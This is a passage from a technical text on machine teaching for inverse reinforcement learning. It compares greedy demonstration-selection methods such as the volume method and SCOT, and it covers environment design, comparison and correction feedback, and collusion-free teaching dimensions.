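A teacher who can compute the behavioural equivalence class still has to find the fewest demonstrations that convey it. Trying every combination is infeasible, since a 9-by-9 grid with one demonstration for each starting cell has 2⁸¹ possible sets, about 2.4 × 10²⁴. The practical algorithms therefore build the set greedily, adding the demonstration that contributes most at each step. Cakmak and Lopes measure a demonstration's contribution by the volume of reward weights it rules out, while Brown and Niekum count the half-space constraints it supplies.

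### Ruling out weights by volume

Cakmak and Lopes assume that every weight lies between two fixed limits, so the possible weight vectors fill a cube with one dimension for each feature. Their algorithm draws many weight vectors at random from this cube and calculates the share that satisfy all the constraints from the demonstrations chosen so far. This share is an estimate of how much the learner still doesn't know. At each step the algorithm tries every starting state, works out the optimal trajectory from it, and adds the trajectory whose constraints leave the fewest vectors. It stops when the share falls below a threshold the user sets.

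If we draw 1,000 weight vectors for the six-cell grid, with both weights between −1 and 1, an average of 500 remain after a demonstration from the bottom left cell, about 240 after one from the grey cell, 125 after one from the bottom middle, and about 49 after one from the top right corner. The algorithm picks the top right demonstration because it leaves the fewest vectors, and that demonstration alone is also the optimal teaching set.

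Cakmak and Lopes tested the algorithm on two small maps with three features, which they also gave to human teachers. On one map, the agent has to reach a star across light and dark ground. When both kinds of ground carried the same penalty, the algorithm chose a single demonstration, starting at the farthest point from which two routes to the star are equally long. When dark ground carried a higher penalty, the algorithm chose a start where the longer, lighter route is only just worth taking. The other map has two goals, and the algorithm chose starts around the point where the agent is indifferent between them. This map needed more than one demonstration, because a walk to one goal could also mean that the agent is avoiding the other.

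All these starts lie close to a point of indifference because choices there rule out wrong weights that are close to the true ones. The boundary of a half-space consists of the weights that make two options equally good, so it passes close to the true weights when they make the options almost equal. A choice between a very good option and a very bad one puts the boundary far from the true weights, where it excludes only weights that are badly wrong.

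Cakmak and Lopes also trained the same learner on optimal demonstrations that started in random places. To choose the right actions as often as it did with the demonstrations the algorithm selected, the learner needed about 16 times as many randomly started ones on the two terrain tasks and about 8 times as many on the two tasks with two goals.

### Where volume misleads

The stopping threshold is hard to set because it applies to the volume of the remaining weights rather than to policy loss. On the six-cell grid, the behavioural equivalence class fills 4.9% of the cube. With a threshold of 1%, the algorithm would never stop, because no optimal demonstration can rule out weights inside the class. A threshold of 15% would let it stop after a demonstration from the bottom middle cell, even though the remaining weights include some under which the agent crosses the grey cell and loses 15.7.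 The right threshold differs between environments, and calculating it requires already knowing the equivalence class.

A more serious problem is that the volumes become tiny as the number of features grows. Suppose that behaving well requires the learner to know the order of ten weights, from largest to smallest. Ten weights can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, so the weights in the correct order fill less than a three-millionth of the cube. Of a million random samples, about three remain once nine of the weights are in order. The count may well reach zero before the learner knows the full order, and then no further demonstration can lower it. Computing the volume exactly is not a practical alternative, because that problem is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem in NP.

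The algorithm can also estimate zero uncertainty when the learner knows very little. Suppose a route over red cells and a route over grey cells are equally good, and the teacher demonstrates both. One demonstration implies that w·(μ(s,a) − μ(s,b)) ≥ 0 and the other implies that it is ≤ 0, so the expression must equal zero. With three features, the weights that satisfy this equation form a plane inside a cube. A plane has no volume, so random samples never land on it and the estimated uncertainty drops to zero, even if the third weight could still be anything.

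The greedy rule favors demonstrations that cause this failure, because once a demonstration has passed through a state with tied actions, showing the other tied action always appears to remove all the remaining uncertainty. In one of Brown and Niekum's examples, the algorithm stopped at this point without having shown what to do from the top right corner or given any evidence about whether red or grey cells were better.

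A teacher can avoid the false zero by never showing more than one of the tied actions. Brown and Niekum tried this on 6-by-6 grids, using a million samples. With ten or more features the volume method still chose too few demonstrations, and the number it chose levelled off and even fell slightly as they added features.

### Covering the constraints

Brown and Niekum's alternative, Set Cover Optimal Teaching (SCOT), does not estimate volumes at all. A finite environment has a finite list of half-space constraints, and a set of demonstrations that supplies every constraint that matters conveys the whole class. SCOT has five steps:

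1. Solve the environment for the optimal policy and compute the feature counts μ(s,a) for every state and action.
2. Write down the half-space constraint for every optimal action and every alternative to it. Rescale the constraints to a common length and delete duplicates.
3. Delete redundant constraints. To test a constraint, set it aside and use linear programming, a standard method for optimising a linear quantity under linear inequalities, to see whether the remaining constraints allow any weights that violate it. If they don't, it is redundant.
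4. Generate an optimal trajectory from every possible starting state, or several if there are tied actions, and list which of the remaining constraints each one supplies.
5. Add the trajectory that supplies the most missing constraints, and repeat until none is missing.

On the six-cell grid, steps 2 and 3 leave only the two constraints that define the class. The trajectory from the top right corner supplies both, so SCOT stops after one demonstration.

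SCOT solves for an optimal policy only once and never runs the learner. A tie does not create false certainty, because SCOT treats the two opposite inequalities as separate items on its list and continues until it has covered the rest.

Brown and Niekum compared the two methods on 20 random 9-by-9 grids with eight features. Each demonstration was a single state-action pair, and a Bayesian IRL learner then inferred the reward. They also tested SCOT without step 3 and pairs drawn at random from the optimal policy.

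| Method | State-action pairs | Policy loss | Wrong actions | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volume, 10 thousand samples | 3.9 | 1.722 | 44.1% | 248 |
| Volume, 10 million samples | 8.5 | 0.555 | 18.6% | 10,291 |
| SCOT | 17.2 | 0.001 | 0.7% | 1 |
| SCOT without step 3 | 66.7 | 0.001 | 0.6% | 12 |
| Random pairs | 17.7 | 0.015 | 10.1% | 0 |

The volume method chose the smallest sets, but those sets did not teach the task. Giving it a thousand times as many samples made it take about 40 times as long and added fewer than five pairs. Step 3 of SCOT makes the lesson much smaller. Without it, the algorithm showed most of the 81 cells, and the extra 50 or so pairs brought no noticeable improvement.

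The random pairs are a reason not to generalize from the 16-fold gain on the terrain maps. About as many random pairs as SCOT chose taught the task far better than the volume method did. Careful selection reduced the share of wrong actions from 10% to under 1%, but most of the errors it prevented were minor, since the average loss with random pairs was only 0.015. The experiment does not show how many random pairs would have matched SCOT, which needed an action from about a fifth of the cells. The terrain maps had fewer features, and each demonstration was a whole trajectory, so a single well-chosen start could convey much more.

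### What the greedy guarantee covers

Brown and Niekum state that SCOT is a (1 − 1/e)-approximation to the smallest teaching set, where 1 − 1/e is about 0.63. This bound applies to maximum coverage, a different problem in which the number of sets is fixed and the aim is to cover as many items as possible. Filmus, Schwartz and Smal (2024) recount in *Separating Coverage and Submodular* that a 1978 result guarantees the greedy algorithm covers at least 63% as many items as the best choice of the same number of sets. SCOT must instead cover every item while trying to minimise the number of sets.

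For that task, as for greedy teaching of classification rules, the guarantee is logarithmic. With n items to cover, the set found is at most about ln n times as large as the smallest possible set, or 4.6 times for a hundred constraints. Dinur and Steurer (2013), in *Analytical Approach to Parallel Repetition*, proved that it is NP-hard to guarantee a factor of (1 − ε) ln n for any ε above zero. *A Chronology of Set Cover Inapproximability Results* (Melder, 2021) traces the two decades of work that led to this result.

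Any set cover problem can be turned into an environment. Each item gets its own feature with a negative weight, and each set gets a corridor whose cells have no features. For each item in the set, the corridor has a side door to a room with that item's feature. An agent that walks past a door shows that the weight of the feature behind it is not positive. To teach the optimal policy with the fewest demonstrations, the teacher has to find the fewest corridors that together contain every kind of door, which is the original set cover problem. The logarithmic limit for set cover therefore also applies to teaching rewards.

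SCOT can come much closer to the optimum than this worst case. When no set contains more than three items, greedy selection uses at most 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 ≈ 1.83 times the minimum number of sets. This bound applies to grids with four actions, where each state-action pair supplies at most three constraints. SCOT chose an average of 17.2 pairs on the 9-by-9 grids, so covering the constraints required at least 9.4 pairs on average. The volume method stopped at an average of 8.5 pairs, so it cannot have covered all the constraints on every grid.

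The 63% bound does apply if the teacher can give only a fixed number of demonstrations and stops SCOT early. Cakmak and Lopes prove the same kind of bound for the volume that their algorithm removes. Neither bound limits policy loss, because the missing constraints may be the ones that most affect the policy. For example, the bottom middle demonstration on the six-cell grid covers only one of the two constraints, so the learner may still cross the grey cell.

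Demonstrations can cover every constraint and still leave an actual learner uncertain about the reward. On the six-cell grid, the single pair "go down from the top right corner" supplies both constraints, so SCOT would present only that pair if demonstrations were one step long. A Bayesian learner works out the best behaviour under each candidate reward, and this pair doesn't let it rule out a positive weight for white cells. With that weight, the best behaviour would be to move among white cells forever, and going down would be as good a first step as any. The learner would consider this reward less likely than the teacher's, but still possible. Brown and Niekum's theorem includes Bayesian IRL, but the proof treats the learner's inequality and the half-space constraint as the same thing. In this example, a full trajectory to the goal rules out the positive weight, because an agent with that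 reward would never end its trajectory.

### How the number of demonstrations grows

With two features, the class is a wedge in a plane. A wedge has two edges, so at most two constraints can bind and two demonstrations are always enough, even if the environment has a million states. (Tied actions can flatten the wedge into a line or a ray, which may take one more.)

With three features, the class is a pyramid with its tip at the origin, and each side is a constraint that some demonstration must supply. The number of sides is limited only by the number of constraints in the environment, which is 81 × 3 = 243 for a 9-by-9 grid with four actions. For example, an environment could have a hundred separate decisions, each of which ends the journey at once and trades off the three features at a slightly different rate. If each decision contributes one side of the pyramid, the teacher has to demonstrate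 all one hundred, because demonstrating one decision doesn't supply the constraint from any other.

By contrast, the size of the teaching set for the linear classifiers that Liu and Zhu studied did not depend on the number of features. Their teacher could invent any item, whereas a teacher of rewards can use only the choices that the environment offers and must get the learner to act correctly in all of them.

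Much of this growth comes from requiring an exact solution. A pyramid with ten sides can closely approximate one with a hundred. A learner who knew only the ten sides would make mistakes only when its options were nearly equal in value, so the mistakes would reduce its reward only slightly. SCOT cannot take advantage of this, because it solves only the exact case, ε = 0. In Brown and Niekum's tests on 6-by-6 grids, the number of demonstrations it chose kept rising as they added features.

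Longer demonstrations can reduce the number needed, because a trajectory supplies constraints from every state it visits. Larian and colleagues extend the same greedy set-cover method to lessons that span several environments.

### A benchmark for learners that ask questions

Brown and Niekum built SCOT into a learner that expects informative demonstrations. They also used it to evaluate active learners, taking the sequence of demonstrations SCOT produces as an estimate of the best questions a learner could have asked.

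The test used 100 random 10-by-10 grids with ten features. In each round the learner picked a starting state and received an optimal trajectory of 20 steps. Under the maximum entropy strategy, it picked the state where it was least sure which action the expert would take. Under the second strategy, it picked the state whose trajectory it expected to change its beliefs most. Under the third, a risk-aware strategy, it estimated for each state how much its current best guess might lose in a bad case (the 95th percentile under its beliefs) and picked the state with the highest estimate.

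All the strategies did about equally well at first. Later, maximum entropy did no better than asking at random, while the other two pulled ahead, and the risk-aware strategy came close to SCOT. Using SCOT as a benchmark let Brown and Niekum see that the best strategy left little room for improvement on these grids, which they could not have learned by comparing the strategies only with each other.

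SCOT is a somewhat loose benchmark, however. The true minimum number of demonstrations is a lower bound on the number of questions, but SCOT may use more than the minimum, so a learner could in principle need fewer questions than SCOT's total. SCOT also orders its demonstrations by how many constraints they supply, and another order might give a lower policy loss after the first few demonstrations.

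### When the best lesson is not optimal behaviour

Both algorithms choose among optimal trajectories, which may avoid the most instructive situations. Walsh and Goschin (2012), in *Dynamic Teaching in Sequential Decision Making Environments*, give the example of billiards. A strong player sets up each shot so that the next one is easy, so a student who watches only strong play rarely sees a difficult shot. Their teacher departs from the optimal policy to show how the environment works, such as the preconditions of an action. Finding the shortest such lesson is NP-hard because the teacher has to plan a tour of the instructive states, as in the travelling salesman problem. Using a greedy tour, their teacher taught the preconditions of every action in a small taxi simulation in 63 steps.

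Someone teaching a reward function can have the same reason to act suboptimally. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes teaching as a game between a human who knows the reward and a robot that does not. Both receive the human's reward, so the human can gain by giving up a little of it now if that teaches the robot to serve them better later.

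In their example, a paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. The human makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ = 0.49, so staples are worth slightly more.

- If the human acts optimally and makes two staples, they are worth 1.02. The robot, which expects optimal behaviour, concludes that θ is somewhere below 0.5. Its average estimate is 0.25, so it makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. The total is 46.92.
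- If the human makes one of each, they are worth 1.00. The robot concludes that θ is 0.5 and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The total is 51.

The human gives up 0.02 and gains 4.1. Making two staples, followed by 90 more, is worth 92(1 − θ), while making one of each leads to a total of 51 whatever θ is. Making one of each is therefore best when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (about 0.446 and 0.554), with the upper limit following by symmetry. A human who acted optimally without regard to the robot would make one of each only when θ is exactly 0.5.

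The robot concludes that θ is 0.5 when it is 0.49, but the error does no harm in this task. The teacher has exaggerated, as a teacher does when it gives a ridge regression learner a label of 2 instead of the true label of 1.

For larger problems, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the human choose the trajectory τ that maximises

θ·φ(τ) − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²

Here θ stands for the reward weights, φ(τ) for the feature totals along the trajectory, and φ_θ for the totals the robot would expect from someone with those weights. The first term is the reward the human collects while teaching. The second penalises trajectories that would mislead the robot about θ, and η sets the strength of this penalty. On a map with two areas of high reward, an optimal agent goes straight to the better one and stays there, so the robot learns little about the other, whereas the instructive trajectory visits both.

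They compared the two kinds of demonstration for 500 random reward functions, with three features and with ten. After instructive demonstrations, the robot earned more of the human's reward and inferred a reward closer to the true one. These results depend on the robot expecting some noise in human behaviour. In a follow-up experiment, it did best when it assumed an intermediate level of rationality. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from a demonstration, while one that expects near-perfect behaviour predicts the same trajectory for many different rewards, so the human cannot show it which is right. A learner that enforced the half-space constraints would do worse still, because it would treat the detour to the second area as optimal and might exclude the true reward.

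Behaviour can also be informative without any intention to teach. In *Human irrationality*, a perfectly rational driver behaves the same way whether or not they care about speed, so watching them reveals nothing about that preference. A short-sighted driver starts to overtake on the right if they like speed and stays in lane if they don't. In simulations on 20 random environments, every bias except loss aversion made behaviour more informative than perfect rationality at some strength, given enough data. But the learner has to know the bias. Treating a biased person as merely noisy could leave the learner worse off than ignoring the behaviour altogether.

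*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to infer rewards from imperfect demonstrators without modelling their mistakes. The learner is given a limit on how much return each demonstrator loses, and it keeps only the rewards under which every demonstrator stays within their limit. Kim and colleagues prove that a sufficiently varied group of demonstrators can convey the rewards that make the best policy optimal, even if none of them comes close to following it.

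In the six-cell grid, a demonstration declared to be imperfect can set a lower limit on grey's weight, which no number of optimal demonstrations can do. With the white weight fixed at −1, optimal demonstrations show only that grey's weight, w₁, is −2.539 or lower, so it could be −20 or −20,000. Suppose a demonstrator walks from the top right corner through the grey cell and declares that this route loses at most 16 compared with the best one. The loss is −2.285 − 0.9w₁, so w₁ can be no lower than about −20.3. The declaration has to be true, however. The teacher's actual weight is −20 and the actual loss is 15.7, so declaring a limit of 12 would lead the learner to exclude every grey weight below −15.9, including the correct one.

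## Teaching across several environments and with other kinds of feedback

A teacher can convey the whole behavioural equivalence class in one environment and still leave the learner badly wrong in another. Suppose the grey cell of the six-cell grid moves to the bottom right corner, while the teacher's weights stay at −1 for white and −20 for grey. No good route from any other cell now goes through grey, so the agent never has to choose between crossing it and going around. Even if the teacher demonstrates from every cell, the learner can conclude only that white's weight is not positive and that grey's weight, with white fixed at −1, is −0.271 or lower. A learner that settles on −1 for both colours behaves perfectly in this layout, but in the original layout it crosses the grey cell when it starts from the top right corner, and loses 15.7.

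A lesson in the original layout works for both layouts, because every grey weight of −2.539 or lower also gives the right behaviour in the new one. Larian and colleagues present a pair of grids with the same one-way relationship. They also sampled 200 layouts of a 2-by-3 grid, with one to five grey cells. Optimal demonstrations narrowed the possible weights to a thin wedge in some layouts but left a much larger region in others.

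### What an environment cannot express

More feedback from the same environment may not help. Suppose greyness and wetness are separate features, but in the first environment the grey cells are exactly the wet ones. Any two trajectories there differ by the same amount in both features, so feedback can reveal only the sum of the two weights. For example, weights of −20 and 0 rank all trajectories there the same way as weights of 80 and −100. An environment with a dry grey cell would distinguish these two pairs of weights.

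The single-environment ambiguity theorem of Larian and colleagues generalises this. Let V₁ be the span of the first environment, meaning all linear combinations of the differences in feature counts between its possible trajectories, and let V₂ be the span of the second. If V₂ contains a direction that V₁ lacks, some reward is consistent with all possible feedback from the first environment but contradicts some feedback from the second. The proof uses a direction u that is orthogonal to everything in V₁ but not to everything in V₂. Adding a multiple of u to the true weights changes no preference in the first environment, and a large enough multiple reverses one in the second.

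The theorem shows that such a reward exists, but not that a learner would choose it or how much the learner would lose by doing so. The pair of grids illustrates how much ambiguity optimal demonstrations leave, which other feedback from the same grid might remove. The theorem doesn't explain the pair, because both grids contain both colours, and if the agent can linger on either colour, the span of each grid is already the whole plane.

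Fixed features limit the problem. Skalse and colleagues consider rewards that can also depend on how an action turns out. If an action has two equally likely outcomes, rewards of 100 and −100 average zero, as do rewards of 0 and 0, so demonstrations cannot be used to distinguish the two pairs. In a new environment where the first outcome has a 60% chance, the first pair averages 20. They prove that wherever the transition probabilities change, the learned reward can take essentially any value.

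### Choosing the environments

In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh let an experimenter who wants to learn an agent's reward choose the environment. In their example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to a square x. The agent would behave the same way if another square, y, were also rewarding, but less so. By moving the walls, the experimenter can discover that the agent values y, and that it prefers y when y is at most four steps away and x is at least eleven.

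No experiment can reveal the reward's scale or, since the process never ends in their setting, a constant added to it. An experimenter with complete control over the transitions can remove the rest of the ambiguity in two stages:

1. Pair up the states and let the agent either stay in one state or move to its partner. The agent's choices halve the candidates for the best state in each round. A similar search finds the worst state.
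2. In every other state, offer the agent a choice between staying forever and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best state otherwise. Adjust α by binary search until the agent is nearly indifferent, which places the state's reward on the scale from worst to best.

The searches run in all states at once, so the number of environments grows only with log(d/ε) for d states and a precision of ε. For 100 states and a precision of 0.01, about 21 environments are enough. The experimenter sees what the agent would do in every state of every environment, as many as 2,100 choices in total, so the number of environments is not the number of demonstrations.

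A teacher who knew the reward would need only four environments, regardless of the number of states or the precision required. In the first, every state offers a move to the best state, and in the second, a move to the worst. In the third, every state offers a gamble just good enough to accept, and in the fourth, one just bad enough to refuse. The last two environments apply the two-example method for teaching a threshold to all states at once.

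Because real experimenters have a limited choice of environments, Amin and Singh propose a greedy rule that picks the environment guaranteed to rule out the largest volume of rewards. They draw fresh samples from the rewards that remain, which avoids the problem of empty samples in Cakmak and Lopes's volume method. They tested the rule on 10-by-10 mazes where one square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. After 25 mazes, the largest error in any square's reward averaged 0.27 with the greedy rule and 0.97 with the better of two random rules. The lowest error from a single maze was above 5.

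In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), the agent faces a series of tasks and receives a demonstration only when it surprises the human by acting suboptimally. The paper bounds the total number of surprises even when nobody selects the tasks to be informative.

*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives an exact condition for demonstrations in two environments to determine the reward up to a constant, when the demonstrator is noisy in a known way. Each environment leaves one unknown per state, but the reward must be the same in both, which gives one equation for each state and action. With six states and four actions, there are 24 equations for 12 unknowns, and the condition is that 11 of the equations are independent.

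Sometimes no number of environments is enough to identify the full reward. If the state includes the weather and the agent can't influence it, a bonus for rainy days never affects behaviour. This ambiguity is harmless as long as the weather stays beyond the agent's control. Rolland and colleagues show more generally that acting well in a particular new environment can require knowing less than the full reward. How much the environments differ also matters. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) measures the difference between two environments by an angle between their sets of transition probabilities and proves a better guarantee of transfer when the angle is larger.

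An experimenter who doesn't know the reward has to guess which environment will be informative. In *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022) choose the environment where even the best policy under the learner's current beliefs has the largest expected loss. Their test maze has three goals and several strips of lava. In a fixed maze the expert always walks to the nearest goal, so the learner never finds out about the other two. With two demonstrations in each of three mazes the method designed, the learner located all three goals and most of the lava. Three random mazes were not enough to do this, and some random mazes blocked the expert's way to every goal.

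Results on simulated robots with altered bodies or gravity were mixed. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the expert 100, rewards learned from chosen environments scored 69 on unfamiliar versions of a swimming robot, and rewards learned from randomly picked environments scored 53. On a running robot, HalfCheetah, chosen environments scored lower than random ones, 35 against 40. Copying the expert scored 130 on the swimming task, so that task did not require a transferable reward.

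Villin and colleagues divide the possible loss in a new environment into two parts. The first shrinks as demonstrations accumulate. The second comes from reward differences that none of the available environments can reveal, so more demonstrations don't reduce it. They achieved their fivefold reduction in demonstrations on sets of 100 random mazes, using a version of their selection rule that skips the warm-up phase their guarantee requires.

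Their rule often picked mazes in which the agent could not reach any goal. The expert in their model is noisy and moves at random when no move is better than another, so the learner can infer from random movement that all the reachable squares are equally good. If the expert never made errors, the learner could not infer this from its wandering, because the expert might prefer the squares it visited.

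### Comparisons, corrections and emergency stops

People can also teach by judging a robot's behaviour. Jeon, Milli and Dragan, in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020), treat all feedback as a choice from a set of options, each of which stands for some robot behaviour. Larian and colleagues apply this idea to four kinds of feedback:

- In a demonstration, the person prefers one trajectory to every alternative with the same start.
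- In a comparison, the person picks the better of any two trajectories.
- In a correction, the person replaces the robot's trajectory with a better one from the same start.
- With an emergency stop, the person shows that they would rather have the robot stay where it is than carry on.

If the person never errs, all four give half-space constraints of the form

w·(Φ(ξ⁺) − Φ(ξ⁻)) ≥ 0

where ξ⁺ is the preferred trajectory, ξ⁻ is the rejected one, and Φ gives the discounted total of each feature along a trajectory. The original six-cell grid shows how much the constraints can differ. In each row below, the trajectories start in the top right corner, and white's weight is fixed at −1.

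| Feedback | Preferred | Rejected | Grey weights still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Walking around grey | Every alternative | −2.539 or lower |
| Correction | Walking around grey | Crossing grey | −2.539 or lower |
| Emergency stop | Staying in the corner forever | Crossing grey | −9.1 or lower |
| Comparison | Staying on white forever, except for one visit to grey at step 7 | Crossing grey | −18.29 or lower |

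A second comparison can set a lower limit on grey's weight, which optimal demonstrations cannot do. If the visit to grey comes at step 6, the wandering trajectory has a return of −20.10, slightly worse than the −19.81 for crossing. The teacher's preference for crossing then shows that grey's weight is no lower than −20.78. Together, the two comparisons place the weight between −20.78 and −18.29.

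### Why the ranking of feedback reverses

Larian and colleagues found that with five pieces of feedback, demonstrations left the smallest set of possible weights, followed by comparisons, corrections and emergency stops. With unlimited feedback, comparisons left the smallest set, followed by corrections, demonstrations and emergency stops.

At first, demonstrations narrow the reward weights w faster than other feedback because each one supplies many constraints. A single comparison, correction or stop supplies one half-space whose boundary passes through the origin, so it always leaves half of the possible directions for w. On the six-cell grid, the demonstration from the top right corner leaves 6%. Further optimal demonstrations on that grid can't reduce this, because they never show which of two bad trajectories is worse. Comparisons can show this, so they can keep narrowing the weights.

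The reversal comes from the unlimited case. Larian and colleagues tested budgets of up to 20 on one small grid, and demonstrations stayed ahead throughout, although comparisons had nearly caught up by a budget of 15.

The limited-budget result also depends on drawing the feedback at random. The two comparisons on the six-cell grid leave only about 0.1% of directions, far less than the best demonstration leaves, because the teacher chose pairs that were almost tied. Random pairs are rarely this informative. In the lava mazes described below, random comparisons taught less than random emergency stops because two random trajectories seldom differ in whether they touch lava. Stops tend to happen at the lava's edge. Counting each piece of feedback as one query also ignores that choosing between two trajectories may take a person much less work than producing one.

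The unlimited result assumes that people can rank any two trajectories without error, even when they start in different places. To prove that comparisons do strictly better, Larian and colleagues also assume that some comparison always adds information that the other kind of feedback cannot. Corrections can come close to violating this assumption. For example, the trajectories in both comparisons on the six-cell grid start in the same corner, so a person could have given these comparisons as corrections.

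Their proof that comparisons include everything demonstrations convey also treats a demonstration as a choice between single trajectories, which is valid only if actions have deterministic outcomes. Suppose an agent chooses a sure outcome worth 5 over a gamble with equal chances of outcomes worth 8 and 0. The demonstration shows that the sure outcome is worth at least the average of the other two. Comparisons show only that its value lies between theirs, which would also be true if it were worth 1. Skalse and colleagues find that error-free comparisons may not be enough to determine optimal behaviour when outcomes are uncertain. Comparisons with Boltzmann noise can convey more, for the same reason that noisy demonstrations can.

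### Choosing environments and feedback together

Larian and colleagues combine both choices in Hierarchical Set Cover Optimal Teaching (HSCOT), which extends SCOT's greedy selection. HSCOT first lists every distinct constraint that the available feedback could supply in any training environment. It then repeatedly picks the environment that can supply the most missing constraints until the chosen environments can supply them all. Finally, it picks feedback within those environments in the same greedy way. The aim is to use as few environments as possible, and then as little feedback as possible.

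Unlike SCOT, HSCOT as described has no step that deletes redundant constraints. Given the two layouts of the six-cell grid, it would teach in both, because the second layout adds constraints that are not yet on the list, even though the first layout's constraints already imply them. Deleting redundant constraints made SCOT's lessons much shorter, so HSCOT may be teaching more than it needs to.

Larian and colleagues tested HSCOT on 50 grids of 6 by 6 cells and on 50 lava mazes. The environments in each group shared the same reward weights. They held out 20% of the environments for testing and repeated the experiment with 10 random seeds. The baseline gave the same amount of feedback but drew it uniformly from the training environments.

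After HSCOT's lessons, the learner had zero loss on the held-out grids with every kind of feedback, and close to zero loss on the held-out lava mazes. The baseline left a loss in both domains. Emergency stops were the weakest form of feedback, leaving an average loss of 0.188 in a map of results for all 50 lava mazes, compared with zero for each of the other three kinds.

When teaching the grids by demonstration, HSCOT used 4.3 environments on average and the baseline used 5.2. In the lava mazes, the averages were 5.5 and 7.1. The lessons were probably short. If the baseline picked one of the 40 training grids at random for each demonstration, it would reach an average of 5.2 different grids after five or six. With so few demonstrations, the choice of grids and starting points matters a great deal.

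Uniform sampling is a weak baseline, however. Larian and colleagues did not test random feedback within well-chosen environments, or well-chosen feedback within random ones, so the results do not show how much each stage of HSCOT contributes. The teacher also knows the true reward and the dynamics of every training environment, and the learner already has the features shared by all the environments. The held-out environments came from the same generator as the training ones, so they are less likely to depend on a reward difference that the lesson could not convey.

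## Secret codes between teacher and learner, and definitions that forbid them

The lesson sizes so far are for a learner who uses a demonstration only to rule out rewards. A learner who knows that a teacher chose the demonstration can also draw inferences from that choice, and may need fewer demonstrations as a result. But this also makes it possible for the two to use a secret code. Suppose there are K candidate rewards and K starting states. Before the lesson, teacher and learner number both lists and agree that a demonstration from state i means reward i. One demonstration can then convey any of the K rewards, even if the learner ignores the agent's actions.

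*An Overview of Machine Teaching* calls such agreements "unfair coding tricks", or collusion. If the theory allowed them, every task with enough starting states would need only one demonstration, and the number of demonstrations would no longer measure anything about the task. A useful definition must exclude these codes while letting the learner draw sensible conclusions from the teacher's choices.

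### A test that catches the code

The six-cell grid is large enough for a code of this kind. For example, suppose white's weight is still −1 and γ is still 0.9, and the learner knows that grey's weight is −0.5, −2 or −20. At −0.5, the agent crosses the grey cell whenever a shortest route leads through it. At −2, it crosses only from the top right corner, where going around takes two extra steps. At −20, it always goes around. Teacher and learner agree that a demonstration starting in the bottom left cell means −20, one starting in the bottom middle cell means −2, and one starting in the bottom right cell means −0.5.

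A teacher whose weight is −20 starts the agent in the bottom left cell. The agent steps up to the goal, and the learner correctly answers −20. The agent would have taken the same step under all three rewards, so its behaviour gave the learner no information.

In 1996, Goldman and Mathias proposed a test that most later work has adopted. The learner must reach the target from the lesson, even if someone adds further correct examples. Suppose the teacher adds a demonstration from the bottom middle cell, in which the agent goes left and then up. The learner now has one demonstration that stands for −20 and one that stands for −2. A teacher whose weight is −2 could have produced the same pair, because the agent takes the same routes from these two cells under both rewards. Any answer the learner gives will be wrong for one of the two teachers, so the code fails the test.

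Kirkpatrick, Simon and Zilles (2019), in *Optimal Collusion-Free Teaching*, write the test as a condition on a teacher T and a learner L together. The teacher assigns to each hypothesis h a lesson T(h), which is a set of examples that are true of h. The learner turns any set of examples into a hypothesis. The pair passes if

- L(T(h)) = h for every h, and
- L(S) = h for every set S that contains T(h) and is consistent with h.

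Teaching sets in the original sense always pass, because no further true example can rule out the target, the only hypothesis left.

### Learners who expect a helpful teacher

The class made up of the empty set and the n singletons shows how much a learner can gain within these rules. Teaching the empty set takes n examples. A version with rewards has n kinds of ground, of which at most one is harmful. An agent that detours around one kind shows that the ground is harmful, and an agent that walks across it shows that the ground is safe. To teach that all the ground is safe, the teacher has to show the agent crossing every kind.

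A learner who assumes that the teacher wastes no examples can do better. This is the idea of Balbach's "optimal teacher" model from 2008. One positive example would have been enough for any singleton, so a teacher who gives two negative examples must mean the empty set. The lesson shrinks from n examples to two. Three later definitions bring it down to one:

- **Recursive teaching dimension (RTD)**, from Zilles and colleagues (2011). Put the hypotheses in an order. The lesson for each hypothesis has to rule out only the hypotheses that come after it. The RTD is the size of the largest lesson under the best order.
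- **Preference-based teaching dimension (PBTD)**, from Gao and colleagues (2017). Teacher and learner share a preference order over the hypotheses, which may leave some pairs unranked but contains no cycles. The lesson for h must be true of h, and the learner must prefer h to every other hypothesis consistent with the lesson. The PBTD is the size of the largest lesson under the best order.
- **No-clash teaching dimension (NCTD)**, from Kirkpatrick and colleagues. Two hypotheses clash if each is consistent with the other's lesson. The NCTD is the size of the largest lesson under the best choice of lessons in which no two hypotheses clash.

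Recursive teaching can put the singletons first and the empty set last. A singleton's positive point rules out every other hypothesis. The empty set has nothing after it to rule out and needs no examples, so the largest lesson has one example. The same lessons work in preference-based teaching if the learner prefers the empty set to every singleton. They also satisfy the no-clash condition, because a singleton's positive point is false of every other hypothesis. No definition can reduce the largest lesson to zero examples, since two hypotheses with empty lessons would clash. In the version with rewards, the learner assumes the ground is safe until it sees a detour.

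The recursive and preference-based dimensions are equal for every finite class, because reversing a recursive order gives a preference order. They can differ for infinite classes. If a threshold can be any real number, no threshold has a finite teaching set, so none can come first in a recursive order. But a learner who prefers the highest threshold that fits needs only one example. To teach θ, the teacher shows that θ itself is positive, which rules out every higher threshold, and the learner picks θ from the rest.

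No-clash lessons can be shorter still. Imagine an agent that may find an apple in one room and a book in another, and that takes whatever it values. It may value both items, only one, or neither, so there are four possible rewards. A demonstration starts in one of the rooms and shows whether the agent takes the item there. Any single demonstration fits two of the four rewards, so no reward can come first in a recursive order with a one-demonstration lesson. Recursive and preference-based teaching therefore both need two. No-clash teaching needs one:

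| The agent values | The teacher shows |
|---|---|
| Neither item | It leaves the apple |
| Only the apple | It leaves the book |
| Only the book | It takes the book |
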